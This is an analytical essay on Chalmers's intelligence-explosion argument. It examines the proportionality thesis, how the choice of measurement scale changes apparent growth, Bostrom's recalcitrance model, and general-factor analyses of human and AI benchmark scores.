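| Generation | Gain of 10% every time | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% … |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
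| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

The halving gains level off about 21 per cent above the start.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott used this kind of case to argue that Chalmers's induction is unsound. Chalmers quotes his objection that a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit", and replies that McDermott overlooked the definition of δ, which sets a minimum size for every step. If δ is 10 per cent, the second machine in the right-hand column of the table doesn't count as AI₂, because it gains only 5 per cent.

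The reply is correct, but it defends only the logic of the argument. Whether anyone will ever be able to build an AI₂ depends on the proportionality thesis, not on how AI₂ is defined. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) makes the same mathematical point as McDermott but uses it against the premise. He argues that AI systems have typically shown diminishing returns, with easy gains at the start and great difficulty afterwards.

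Ord points out that a quantity can grow without limit even if each step adds less than the last, as long as the additions don't shrink too fast. For example, a gain of 10 per cent, followed by gains of a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, would eventually pass any level. But a hundredfold increase would take about 60 billion billion generations, so in practice this would be no more of an explosion than the halving series.

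### Does design skill keep pace?

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one historical example. He suggests that the gap in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet it seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". He thinks a 10 per cent increase in intelligence-related abilities would probably lead to a gain of much more than 10 per cent in the next generation.

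Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment, so it can't show that high returns would continue through a long series of machines. That moment was also at the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Sceptics can accept that returns were high in Turing's time and still expect them to fall.

He also objects that the example switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could avoid this by talking only about design ability, as his second version allows. But then the machines Turing designed would need some design ability, and it isn't obvious that they had any. It also isn't obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. We judge his ability largely by what he designed, and on that evidence the gap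 looks very large.

These objections seem to me decisive against the example, though not against the thesis itself.

Thorstad's case against the proportionality thesis is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the United States, a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that better researchers would still face this problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. For the thesis to hold, each machine's extra skill must make up for the greater difficulty of the next improvement.

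In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini agree that the thesis needs more evidence but find it less outlandish than it may seem. An increase in intelligence could improve design ability indirectly, for example by giving human engineers ideas for a different system that is better at designing AI. The improvement could also take years of trial and error. Allowing for slow, indirect improvement makes the thesis easier to believe, but if each step needs years of human work, the process would probably be too slow for Chalmers's timetable.

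Walsh doubts that skill at a task brings any skill at improving how one learns it. In 2016 he observed that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but that better speech recognition had done nothing to improve deep learning. People still had to make those improvements themselves. AI can now contribute to its own improvement. Ord lists systems that have found better training algorithms, designed a faster way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems. But proportionality also requires those contributions to grow fast enough, and whether they do has to be measured.

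Even the first condition for self-amplification, that a system can create one better than itself, may fail on some measures. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) uses a formal measure of intelligence for idealised machines that know mathematical truths. On this measure, such a machine can't design a successor more intelligent than itself if it knows the successor's code and knows that the successor is mathematically truthful. The result doesn't rule out an explosion, since several machines might collaborate on a design. It also assumes knowledge that designers may lack, since people who train a model can have its complete code without knowing that everything it will assert is true.

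At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience gave Chalmers a version of Good's argument with teachers in place of machines. A superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". Chalmers calls this an analogue, or perhaps a parody, of Good's argument. He answers that we may not be able to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. The limits of the human brain may also bring diminishing returns.

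A defender of the singularity can reply that machines don't have to work within a human brain. But this is a reason to expect proportionality in one field and not the other, and Good's wording contains no such reason. Chalmers thinks the success of the argument may largely depend on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 responses to his article focused on it.

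### When G grows but H does not

Chalmers accepts that even if the thesis holds and programming ability explodes, this might not bring an explosion in anything else we care about, such as the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. He calls this a correlation obstacle.

A correlation between G and H is not enough to remove it. For example, a machine's scientific ability, H, might depend on its programming ability, G, according to the formula H = 100 × G/(G + 100). G and H would then always rise together. At the human level of G = 100, H is 50. After 49 generations of 10 per cent gains, G is 10,672 but H is only about 99, and it can never reach 100. G has grown more than a hundredfold, while H has not doubled. This is why the proof needs loose tracking, under which enough G would take H past any level.

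Ord gives a more realistic example, in which AI might use computing power ever more efficiently, without limit, while a broader measure of ability levels off. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks where a program can check the answer, and performance may stall on tasks without such a check. Chalmers leaves open how strongly other capacities correlate with G, but suspects that enough of them would grow along with it to make any explosion interesting.

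### What we still have to measure

Hutter says that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a definition of intelligence. Hutter mostly agrees with the analysis, but notes that it doesn't show what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would be like.

Even Thorstad accepts that doubts about the word "intelligence" do not defeat the argument. In a 2025 Into AI Safety interview, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he credited Chalmers with this point and suggested replacing intelligence with a bundle of a hundred IQ tests, school tests and other benchmarks. If machines rose far above the human level on all of these, it would be little comfort to say that this wasn't intelligence. Such a bundle could serve as H, but it would be harder to use as G, because a higher score would have to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to build high-scoring machines. And if the score is the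 percentage of questions answered correctly, no successor can double a score of 60 per cent.

The second version of the argument therefore doesn't rely on general intelligence, but it still needs one capacity that we can compare across people and every machine in the chain. Ratios between levels of that capacity must also be meaningful. Chalmers's definition of a measure requires only that a higher number means more of the capacity, though he adds in brackets that we might also want the numbers to reflect how much more. The proof requires that they do, because strict tracking involves comparing one ratio with another. As Bales and colleagues point out, we can't state a proportionality thesis for a capacity whose levels we can only rank. Chalmers notes that a change of scale can make the argument fail. H doesn't need meaningful ratios, since loose tracking depends only on whether a system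 is above a given level.

A single value of G for programming ability depends on how much weight each programming task gets, even though programming ability may seem easier to measure than intelligence. Someone would also have to explain what it means for one machine to be 10 per cent better at programming than another.

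## How the choice of scale changes the shape of growth

Whether one machine is 10 per cent better than another depends on the scale used. Chalmers writes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will "almost certainly" be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Such rescaling keeps the machines in the same order but changes the gaps and ratios between their scores.

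### One chain of machines on three scales

Suppose that G, the self-amplifying capacity in Chalmers's second version, starts at 1 for the human designers and doubles with each generation. Two other scales, 1 + log₂ G and 2 − 1/G, put the same machines in the same order. The first rises by one point each generation, while the second approaches 2 as G rises.

| Generation | G | 1 + log₂ G | 2 − 1/G |
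|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (humans) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 1.875 |
| 7 | 128 | 8 | 1.992 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 1.999 |

The proof requires strict tracking, meaning that a machine's power to build successors grows at least in proportion to its own score. This holds for G. The first machine scores twice as high as the humans, and it builds a machine that scores 4, while the humans built one that scores 2.

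On the logarithmic scale the first machine also scores twice as high as the humans, but it builds a machine that scores 3, only one and a half times the score of the machine the humans built. Strict tracking therefore fails, although the scores still rise without limit. It also fails on the last scale, where no machine ever reaches 2. On that scale the first machine scores 1.5 times as high as the humans, but its successor scores only 1.17 times as high as the first machine.

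The machines are the same in all three columns. If superintelligence means 100 times the human score, the chain reaches it with the seventh machine on the first scale, with the 99th on the second, and never on the third. Rescaling therefore defeats the proof, but it doesn't affect whether the machines can be built. If we agree from what the seventh machine can do that it is superintelligent, it is superintelligent whether we score it at 128, 8 or 1.992.

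Chalmers's first version, where each machine must beat the last by a fixed number of points, still holds on the logarithmic scale, because the scores in that column rise by one point each time. The version with ratios is more fragile and can fail even if only the zero point moves. Subtracting 0.5 from every value of G gives 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 7.5. The first machine now scores three times as high as the humans, but the second scores only 2.3 times as high as the first.

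*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), a formal model of runaway growth, treats two capability measures as equivalent if they differ only in their unit and zero, so it assumes an interval scale. That assumption rules out switching to a logarithmic scale, but Chalmers's proof would also need a fixed zero.

Rescaling can also create an explosion. The scores in the last column rise by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, much like the shrinking series that McDermott used against Chalmers. Dividing 1 by each score's distance from 2 turns the scores back into a series that doubles at each step. So shrinking gains on one scale don't by themselves show that progress is running out.

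### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Singularity writers usually describe growth over time rather than per generation. Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a radical break in human history.

Whether growth is accelerating depends partly on how we measure the rate. Absolute growth is the number of units gained, so going from 1 to 2 is the same as going from 2 to 3. Relative growth is the percentage gained, so going from 1 to 2 is the same as going from 2 to 4. One equation, which Ord takes from economics, covers the main cases. If *A* is a measure of capability and *k* is a positive constant, then

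d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*.

- With *r* = 0, growth is linear. *A* gains the same number of units every year.
- With *r* = 1, growth is exponential. *A* gains the same percentage every year, so it accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative terms.
- With *r* greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage itself keeps rising, and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date.

Exponential growth can be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that at 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even with a doubling every two years, it would take twenty years. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth.

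The best-known hyperbolic forecast dates from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, and population growth had slowed long before it. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

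The curve fitted the past well, but the growth didn't continue. The choice of scale didn't cause this failure, because nobody disputes how to count people. A forecast about machine intelligence could fail in the same way, and its scale also has to be justified.

### Bostrom's equation and its missing units

Bostrom models the growth of a machine's intelligence, *I*, with the equation

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

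*O* is optimisation power, the design effort that goes into improving the machine, weighted by its quality. *R* is recalcitrance, the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If the machine does the design work itself, *O* rises with its intelligence, *I*, and the shape of growth depends on *R*. Growth is exponential if *R* is constant and hyperbolic if *R* is inversely proportional to *I*.

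Thorstad reports that in one version of the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. The equation d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*)*I* comes very close to these figures if intelligence, *I*, starts at 1. In the brackets, the 1 stands for a constant effort by outside researchers and the *I* for the machine's own effort, which at first is just as large. Multiplying by the *I* outside the brackets is equivalent to dividing by a recalcitrance of 1/*I*.

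Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers the opposite case, in which recalcitrance rises steadily with intelligence because the easy discoveries come first. Effort and difficulty then rise together, and intelligence's growth settles into a straight line. Benthall also points out that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance.

The missing units matter because recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of intelligence gained. Suppose a machine's intelligence goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, from 2 to 4 in the second and from 4 to 8 in the third, and these gains take 1, 2 and 4 units of effort. Each unit of intelligence takes one unit of effort, so recalcitrance is constant. On the logarithmic scale, the same machine gains one point each year while the effort doubles, so recalcitrance doubles annually. Bostrom's optimism and Benthall's pessimism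 about recalcitrance therefore can't be compared until both use the same scale.

### When a curve reaches infinity

A rise to infinity at a finite date is harder to remove by rescaling. Suppose that in the chain where G doubles, the first doubling takes nine months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to 18 months, by which point G has passed every finite level. 1 + log₂ G has too, because log₂ G grows without limit whenever G does. Ord shows that the same holds for any two measures where unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other.

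The explosion disappears on a scale with a ceiling. On the scale 2 − 1/G, the machines go from 1 to 1.5 in the first nine months and from 1.5 to 1.75 in the next four and a half. They gain one eighteenth of a point a month in both periods, and their growth follows a straight line that reaches 2 after 18 months.

Ord compares such cases to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from the coordinates used to describe something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had an infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that different coordinates remove it.

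Ord's example for AI is the average time between a machine's mistakes. Suppose that three successive machines make one mistake in every 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tasks. The number of tasks per mistake grows tenfold each time, while the success rate goes from 99 to 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. If the number of tasks per mistake reached infinity on some date, the machine would stop making mistakes on those tasks, but it might still be no good at anything else.

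The same comparison weakens one of Benthall's arguments against an explosion. He argues that the calculations behind a prediction can't be more accurate than perfect, so the recalcitrance of accuracy becomes infinite at that limit. This is true on a scale that ends at perfect accuracy. But if we measure accuracy by the time between mistakes, a machine could approach the same limit at a steady or even rising pace. Benthall is still right that a perfectly accurate machine has nothing more to gain from accuracy.

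Ord proves that if machines improve in separate generations, capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if it grows without limit and the generations shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. The second condition involves only calendar time, so it doesn't depend on the choice of intelligence scale. If the generations last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, so capability never reaches infinity in finite time, however large the gains. The same is true if no generation can be shorter than a day.

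Ord therefore thinks growth would more likely be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a finite date, as with monthly gains of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 and so on. But whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale. If the logarithm of a quantity grows exponentially, the quantity itself grows much faster than exponentially, and either could be the official measure.

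So nobody is likely to observe the property that best survives rescaling. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects capability to become infinite, and most would expect the equations to stop fitting before the date when they predict this. Over any finite period, some choice of scale will turn a steadily rising curve into a straight line. The shape of a graph of machine intelligence is therefore informative only if there is an independent reason for the scale on its vertical axis.

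### Computing power and performance

Hardware has an obvious scale, the number of transistors. Thorstad reports a 33-millionfold increase from 1972 to 2022, which is about 25 doublings. On a logarithmic scale that starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each doubling, the same increase is from 1 to 26. Both figures describe the hardware correctly, but readers could draw very different conclusions about intelligence from them.

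Thorstad asks anyone who uses the larger figure to explain what kind of intelligence has grown 33 millionfold, and why that kind should bring proportionate gains in design ability or extraordinary powers. He doesn't claim that the figure is impossible. His demand is fair, because if we choose a scale on which intelligence has already exploded, we can't assume that a thousandfold increase on that scale would be especially impressive, since computers would already have had several.

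Thorstad's own view is that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. His main evidence comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, who collected records of computing power and performance in five fields. They found that exponential increases in computing power went with roughly linear gains in performance. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with:

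- 242 more Elo points in chess, based on 31 programs from 1957 to 2019
- 246 more Elo points in Go
- a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error in American temperature forecasts three days ahead
- 6.7 more points out of 100 for predicting the shapes of proteins, based on only five systems
- 43 percentage points more success in BP's exploratory offshore drilling, after allowing for the fact that the easier sites were running out.

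These results depend on the units of performance as well as the units of computing power. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. If one player has four times the strength of another, the stronger player's odds of winning are four to one. The table converts the chess result into these odds, starting with two equal programs and giving one more and more computing power. The expected score counts a draw as half a win.

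| Computing power | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 times | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 times | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

In the invented chain of machines, Elo rises in a straight line, the odds multiply by four at each step, and the expected score levels off below 100 per cent. All three patterns describe the same chess programs. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year. This growth is linear in Elo but exponential in the odds against a fixed opponent, which improved by about 24 per cent a year.

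Thorstad invites his opponents to supply measures that show consistent exponential improvement, and says no plausible ones have appeared. The odds of winning at chess, however, seem to be such a measure.

He could reply that the odds still rise more slowly than computing power, increasing fourfold for every tenfold increase in computing. But this doesn't support his further conclusion that exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in computing. That would follow if performance rose with the logarithm of computing power, as Elo does. If each tenfold increase in computing multiplies performance by four, exponential growth in computing still produces exponential growth in performance, but at a lower rate.

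Three of the other measures have a built-in limit. A forecast can't have an error below zero, and neither the protein score nor the drilling success rate can go above 100 per cent. Performance on these scales could never have kept pace with exponential growth in computing power, however good the programs became. The typical error in a three-day forecast was 3 degrees in 2017. If it falls by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in computing power, even this linear trend can last for only nine more tenfold increases.

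In weather forecasting, Thorstad's conclusion still holds on the scales that users would choose. People care about degrees when they decide what to wear or when to harvest. Another natural measure is how many days ahead a forecast can be made without losing accuracy, and the fitted lines imply that each extra day takes, very roughly, thirty times the computing power. On both measures, equal gains take ever larger amounts of computing. In chess, it is much less clear which scale users would choose.

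### Does intuition choose the scale?

Chalmers answers the problem of rescaling by restricting the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence. The fit must be close enough that the conclusion really does mean there will be AI far more intelligent than humans. If superintelligence is defined as 100 times the human score, for example, a machine with that score must be reasonable to call superintelligent.

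Intuition rules out some scales. If one machine could do in a day what another needed a century for, a measure that scored them at 1.999 and 1.875 would hide a difference that almost anyone would call enormous. But intuition helps less in choosing between a measure and its logarithm. Most people would say a human is far more intelligent than a mouse, but few would have a view on whether the ratio is ten or a million. Even in chess, where players have much experience of differences in skill, both Elo ratings and the odds behind them fit what players know.

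In the two-capacity version of the argument, intuition matters more for H, the capacity we care about, than for G. Suppose each machine in an endless chain builds the best successor it can, and each successor is at least slightly better than its maker. If we label the machines 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and call the label G, strict tracking holds along the whole chain simply because of how we chose the labels. It would hold even if the gains were 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on.

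But that chain would not satisfy the next premise, that enough G raises H above any level. If H is the original score, it levels off about 21 per cent above its starting value, however high the labels go. A generous scale for G therefore makes the first premise easier to satisfy and the second harder.

The safest way to state the conclusion is to describe a level of H, such as the ability to do a century's worth of present-day science in a year, without using a scale. Rescaling can't change whether any machine reaches that level or which one reaches it first.

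## Machines that are better at some tasks and worse at others

When machines are compared on several abilities, their order can depend on how much weight each ability gets, as it did for the invented machines B and C. Rescaling a single measure changes only the gaps between machines. The choice of weights matters less when abilities are closely correlated, since a single score loses little information if a machine that is better at one task is nearly always better at the rest.

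### The general factor in human test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others because of a single underlying variable, general intelligence or *g*. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many populations and with many kinds of test, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

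Principal component analysis is a common way to look for such a variable. It puts all the test scores on the same scale, then finds the weighted sum that varies most from person to person. This sum, called the first principal component, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the total variation in human test scores.

These percentages should be compared with a baseline. If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r* (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match), the first component accounts for (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variation. With five tests, that is 20 per cent if the tests are unrelated, 60 per cent if *r* is 0.5 and 100 per cent if *r* is 1. A high percentage mostly means that the tests correlate strongly.

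The statistician Cosma Shalizi attacks *g*, the general factor of intelligence, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He points out that if all the tests in a set correlate positively, algebra guarantees a leading factor to which every test contributes positively. Shalizi generated random positive correlations for five imaginary tests a thousand times. On average, a single factor described 47 per cent of the variation, although no common cause had produced the correlations.

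Another of Shalizi's simulations follows a model that Godfrey Thomson devised in 1914. It gave 1,000 imaginary people 2,766 independent abilities, so being good at one did not make a person more likely to be good at another. Each of eleven tests added up hundreds of these abilities, and many abilities counted towards several tests. A single factor described 48 per cent of the variation in the scores (the average over a thousand repeats was 29 per cent), and the scores passed a standard check for having only one factor. The scores were correlated only because the tests shared abilities.

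The psychologist Eric Turkheimer points out in Cato Unbound (2007) that explaining a set of correlations can take any number of dimensions, even when all the correlations are positive.

Neither argument shows that *g* doesn't exist. Shalizi compares factor analysis to a stopped watch, which might show the right time but gives no evidence of what the time is. He also accepts that IQ scores have some power to predict things like college grades. The cause of the correlations hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters much more for predicting how unfamiliar machines will perform, because a pattern with a single underlying cause is more likely to hold when the design changes than one that comes from overlapping tests.

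### General factors in AI benchmark scores

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) as the tests. The correlations between benchmarks are high. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

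Several analyses have also found a strong first factor. Krakauer studied major models released from 2019 to 2025. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative tasks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses WILD, a dataset of model responses. Epoch AI analysed the data behind its capability index in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

| Study | Data | Variation the first factor accounts for |
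|---|---|---:|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models, 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | Responses in the WILD dataset | Almost 70% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 or later, models with at least 8 scores | About half |

We can't compare these percentages directly, because the baseline depends on the number of benchmarks. Five unrelated benchmarks would give 20 per cent, and a larger set much less, so Epoch AI's figure of one half may be as impressive as some of the higher ones. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which may exaggerate whatever the models have in common.

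The method of marking can also affect the result. In *AGC-Bench*, the factor accounted for 73.6 per cent of the variation on tasks marked with a formula and 85.5 per cent on tasks marked by another language model. Differences between the two sets of tasks may explain some of this gap, but a model that favours the same qualities in every task could also make scores on different tasks more alike.

Some of the correlation comes from the passage of time, because if newer models are better at everything, any two benchmarks will correlate across old and new models. Krakauer removed the average upward trend from each benchmark and found that the first factor still accounted for 77 per cent. That is close to the 66 per cent in an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who preferred the term "general achievement" to "general intelligence".

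Krakauer argues that the factor weakened as models became more specialised. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven models from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four later ones. The last group included the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But four models are too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges. The correlations could also weaken without any specialisation, because benchmarks stop separating the best models once they score near the maximum.

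Krakauer also looked at what remained after removing the general factor. Models that did unusually well for their overall level at competition mathematics also tended to do so at advanced science questions, and the same was true of school arithmetic and short programming tasks. The average correlation among the remainders was −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of trade-offs. However, subtracting a shared component from five tests makes the remainders roughly cancel out, so the average has to be close to −0.25 for any set of models. The pairings are therefore better evidence of trade-offs than the negative average.

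The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's finding of a single factor with a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, who found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Epoch AI found a possible second component, only slightly stronger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at multi-step computer tasks, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics than their general level would suggest. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

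Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since a company that concentrated on computer tasks didn't also get outstanding mathematics. Epoch AI regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though that data might improve other skills too.

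### Why a new design may not fit the pattern

In an example from Shalizi's course on data mining, the leading factor across ten measurements of cars is roughly size. Larger cars weigh more, cost more, have bigger engines and travel fewer miles per gallon. But an electric car can be heavy, powerful and expensive with no petrol engine, and can use little energy per mile. The factor describes cars of one general design, and nobody could have used it to predict what an electric car would be like.

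AI models could also have a general factor for reasons specific to how they are developed. Krakauer notes that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train most of them on overlapping text from the internet, and aim at benchmarks they know in advance. People who take an IQ test don't share a design history like this.

The factor that describes people doesn't carry over to machines either. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) confirmed a general factor among 156 language models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They then gave ten more recent models tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The eleven human volunteers found it hard to remember earlier moves, and scored almost perfectly once they could see a list of them.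 The models had the list from the start, but several did very badly when the boxes appeared only as an image. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with images alone and 0.99 with images and a text description that added no new information.

These particular weaknesses may disappear in later models. Even if they do, a score on one part of a test can predict scores on the other parts for humans but not for machines.

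The same caution applies to machines that AI systems might design. The models in these studies are mostly commercial products meant to do many things well. A machine that concentrated on building a better AI researcher might produce a successor with a very different profile of abilities, and we couldn't infer what else that successor could do from the correlations among today's products.

### The case against a ladder of intelligence

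In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects a single scale of intelligence. He argues that if intelligence had one dimension, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, but no measurement lets us do so. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do. Kelly therefore considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He expects AI to bring many new kinds of mind, "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion". The Cambrian explosion was a period over 500 million years ago when many new forms of animal appeared.

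Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* replies that comparisons of intelligence can be meaningful even if intelligence has several dimensions. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing and hitting. Every professional centre fielder is far better than the essay's author at all three, and so is clearly the better player. A reader objected in the comments that we know which skills a centre fielder needs, but may not know the components of intelligence. This is a fair point, but it makes the comparison hard to check rather than meaningless.

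Kelly's better argument is that no machine will surpass us at everything, because engineers can't optimise every dimension at once. He says that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require a machine that is better at everything, and trade-offs apply mainly to designs with the same resources. A new laptop is better than one from the 1980s at almost every computing task, because it has far more computing power and memory to divide among them.

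Chollet reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He cited the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist, and argued that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, just as octopus intelligence is specialised in the problem of being an octopus. He added that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

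In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky gives much the same answer as Legg and Hutter, that some methods are more general than others in a world with regularities. He compares two ways to predict a biased coin. One always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. The other is Laplace's rule of succession, which after *M* heads and *N* tails gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2).

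If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the fixed rule is slightly better at first, and Laplace's rule catches up after a couple of hundred tosses. If the coin lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, Laplace's rule will give about 8 per cent after a hundred typical tosses, while the fixed rule will still give 73 per cent. Neither rule is better for every coin, but Laplace's rule does slightly worse in one case and much better in most others. People are more general than octopuses in the same sense, which is why people have been able to walk on the Moon.

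This reply refutes the claim that nothing can be more general than anything else. It doesn't give us a way to rank every machine against every other, because two machines can each be much better than the other at a wide range of different tasks.

After hearing Chalmers speak in New York, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++. When listeners objected that intelligence is hard to measure, Chalmers appealed to "an unspecified quantity 'G'". Chalmers's published article does define the three labels, given a measure of intelligence, and states exactly which conditions G must meet. But Pigliucci is right that this doesn't identify G, and until someone does, nobody can check whether it grows as the argument requires.

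Chalmers replies to Dennett that a human-centred measure would at least capture something we care about. He adds that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure that humans did not devise. This is possible, but someone or something would still have to choose that measure.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that there is a non-arbitrary way to divide all mental work into types of task, weight them and combine the results into a single score. For any formula, another about as plausible would give a machine a very different score. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. On their view, neither such an error nor a brilliant result on one test is enough to show whether a machine has great general intelligence.

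They also argue that a singularity graph showing exponential growth in intelligence needs intelligence on its vertical axis, so without a single ordering of intelligence "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". This is correct, but a narrower quantity might still grow exponentially.

### Dominance and weights

The centre-fielder example relies on dominance, which requires no weights. If one machine is at least as good as another at every task and better at one or more, it has a higher weighted average whenever every task has positive weight. Rescaling the scores for a task does not change this.

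Dominance may be rare, however. Suppose two machines are equally good overall, and a coin toss decides which is better at each task. With two tasks, the chance that one machine dominates the other is 1 in 2. With ten tasks, it is 1 in 512. A strong general factor makes dominance more common, but even a machine that is much better than its predecessor overall does not dominate it if it is slightly worse at a single trivial task.

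When neither machine dominates, the weights decide. Suppose that machine D succeeds at 90 per cent of programming tasks and 40 per cent of research-planning tasks, while machine E succeeds at 70 per cent of both. If programming has weight *w* and planning has weight 1 − *w*, the averages are

D: 90*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 40 + 50*w*  and  E: 70.

D and E score the same when *w*, the weight on programming, is 0.6. With equal weights, E leads 70 to 65. With a weight of 0.7 on programming, D leads 75 to 70.

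The weight at which D overtakes E also depends on the scale. If we measure success by odds instead of percentages, D's scores become 9 (nine successes for each failure) and 2/3, and both of E's become 7/3. D then leads whenever programming has a weight above 0.2. Equal weights are therefore not a neutral choice, because they favour E when success is measured in percentages and D when it is measured in odds.

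### Combining rankings from several benchmarks

One way to avoid comparing scores on different scales is to use only the order of the machines on each benchmark. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this has a price. His theorem was originally about combining voters' preferences, but benchmarks can take the place of voters. *ArrowFlow* (2026) lists three conditions that a method of combining rankings might be expected to meet:

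- If one machine beats another on every benchmark, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two machines depends only on their order on each benchmark, and not on how any third machine performs.
- No single benchmark always decides the result.

With three or more machines, no method can meet all three conditions and still produce a full ranking for every possible set of results.

Ranking machines by majority vote across benchmarks can fail to produce an overall winner. Suppose machines X, Y and Z finish in the order X, Y, Z on one benchmark, Y, Z, X on a second and Z, X, Y on a third. X beats Y on two of the three benchmarks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two.

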